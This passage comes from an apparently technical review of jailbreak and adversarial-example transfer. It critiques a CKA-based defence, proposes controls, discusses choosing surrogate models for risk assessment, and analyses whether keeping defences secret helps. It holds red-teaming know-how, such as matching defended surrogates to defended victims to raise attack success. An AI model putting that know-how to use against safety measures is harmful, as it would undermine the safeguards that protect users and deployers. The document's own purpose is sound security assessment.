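The correlation that motivated the defence also held only among related models. Pairs of related models with higher CKA tended to share more attacks (a rank correlation of 0.91, or 0.78 before the researchers excluded one model), but among models from different families the correlation was −0.34. Most of the surrogates in the main test came from a different family than the victim, and for those the result gives no reason to expect that lowering CKA would help.

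Several controls could settle the question:

- Leave out the CKA term and retune the other four weights until refusals and ability match the full method. The published tests changed one weight at a time, so they could not find such a setting.
- Keep the CKA, coherency and KL terms and remove both terms that teach refusal.
- Shuffle the anchor's hidden vectors among the prompts before training. The adapter would still have to rearrange the prompts, but no longer away from the structure the two models share. If transfer fell just as far, similarity to the anchor would not be the reason.
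- Measure the change in similarity to each of the 20 surrogates, and check whether transfer falls most from those the model has moved away from. Attacks from Mistral's anchor fell from 47% to 1% and those from the 18 other models from 34% to 1%, which shows no special effect for the anchor, though both rates are too close to zero to fall much further.

All of these runs should also include attacks built directly on the finished model. On Mistral, the success rate of direct attacks of the main type fell from 76% to 40%, so the model had become harder to fool in general. The success rate of transferred attacks fell further, but this does not prove that similarity had a separate effect, because a transferred prompt is already fixed and, unlike a direct attack, can't be adjusted to get around a defence.

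Changing the surrogate instead of the victim avoids this difficulty. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* describes training surrogates to imitate their victims. The models' representations became more similar, and attacks built on the surrogates transferred better. The victims did not change, so extra safety training cannot explain the result. But imitation also makes the surrogate's answers more like the victim's, and the experiments do not separate the effect of more similar answers from the effect of more similar hidden representations.

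### Choosing surrogates by CKA

An assessor cannot test a model against every possible surrogate. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, from November 2025, proposes choosing some that resemble the model and some that do not. For a model $M_p$ and candidate surrogates $S_i$, the two groups are

$$M_1 = \{S_i : \mathrm{CKA}(S_i, M_p) \ge r_1\}, \qquad M_2 = \{S_i : \mathrm{CKA}(S_i, M_p) \le r_2\}$$

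with suggested thresholds of about $r_1 = 0.55$ and $r_2 = 0.35$ for convolutional image networks. The assessor uses at least three surrogates in all, preferably five or more, with at least one from each group. The reasoning is that similar surrogates probably share the most attacks with the model, while dissimilar ones cover attacks that the first group would miss. A regression then turns the results into an estimate of risk.

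The paper contains no experiments and does not work out the regression. Its thresholds lie close to the ends of the narrow range of scores that Klause and Bunzel measured, so few surrogates would qualify for either group. Calculating CKA another way would require different thresholds. The scores in their data also did not correlate consistently with transfer, so the regression would have little signal to fit.

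The proposal is still useful as a rule for choosing varied surrogates. An assessor who tests only relatives of the deployed model may miss an unrelated surrogate that works better. Calculating CKA requires the model's hidden activations, so the developer can apply the rule but an outsider who sees only the model's answers cannot. One could test the rule by comparing surrogates chosen this way with an equal number chosen at random, to see which set contains the more successful attack. The report to the developer should give the highest success rate as well as the average, since a real attacker would choose the best surrogate.

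### Knowing whether a model is defended

A more practical criterion for choosing surrogates is whether they have defences of their own. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the average rise in the victims' error rates compared with unaltered images. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

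| Rise in error rate (points) | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended victims | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended victims | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended victims | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended victims | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Attackers do better when the surrogate matches the victim. The strongest attack on defended CIFAR-10 models added 4.6 points when it used an undefended surrogate and 17.2 when it used a defended one. Tests that use only undefended surrogates, as most benchmarks do, can therefore understate the risk to a defended model by a factor of almost four.

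Shared representations might explain why matching helped, but Fenaux and colleagues did not measure them. Matching helped more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, which counts slightly against that explanation, because adversarially trained networks develop similar representations on ImageNet but mostly do not on CIFAR-10.

To estimate the value of secrecy, Fenaux and colleagues treat the choice of models as a game. For one attack on ImageNet, the victims' error rates are:

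| Error rate (%) | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

A developer who announces the choice in advance should choose a defended model, and the attacker will respond with a defended surrogate, for an error rate of 36.41%. A developer who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by using an undefended model at random, with probability $q$. The best $q$ makes both surrogates equally effective:

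$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

This gives $q = 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%, so disclosure raises the error rate by 0.34 points. Across the nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure raised the error rate by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and had no effect in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the attack, the increase was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

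These losses are tiny, and they assume that the attacker plays perfectly and that the developer will sometimes deploy an undefended model. Secrecy helps more if the attacker guesses wrong. In the table, an attacker who uses an undefended surrogate against a defended model loses 6.4 points. But an attacker who can submit several images could try both kinds of surrogate, so an assessor should not count secrecy as protection.

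The same reasoning applies to AnchorRep, whose adapters are public. None of the 20 surrogates in its transfer tests had the defence. An assessor could add the adapter to one model, build attacks on it, and test them on another defended model.
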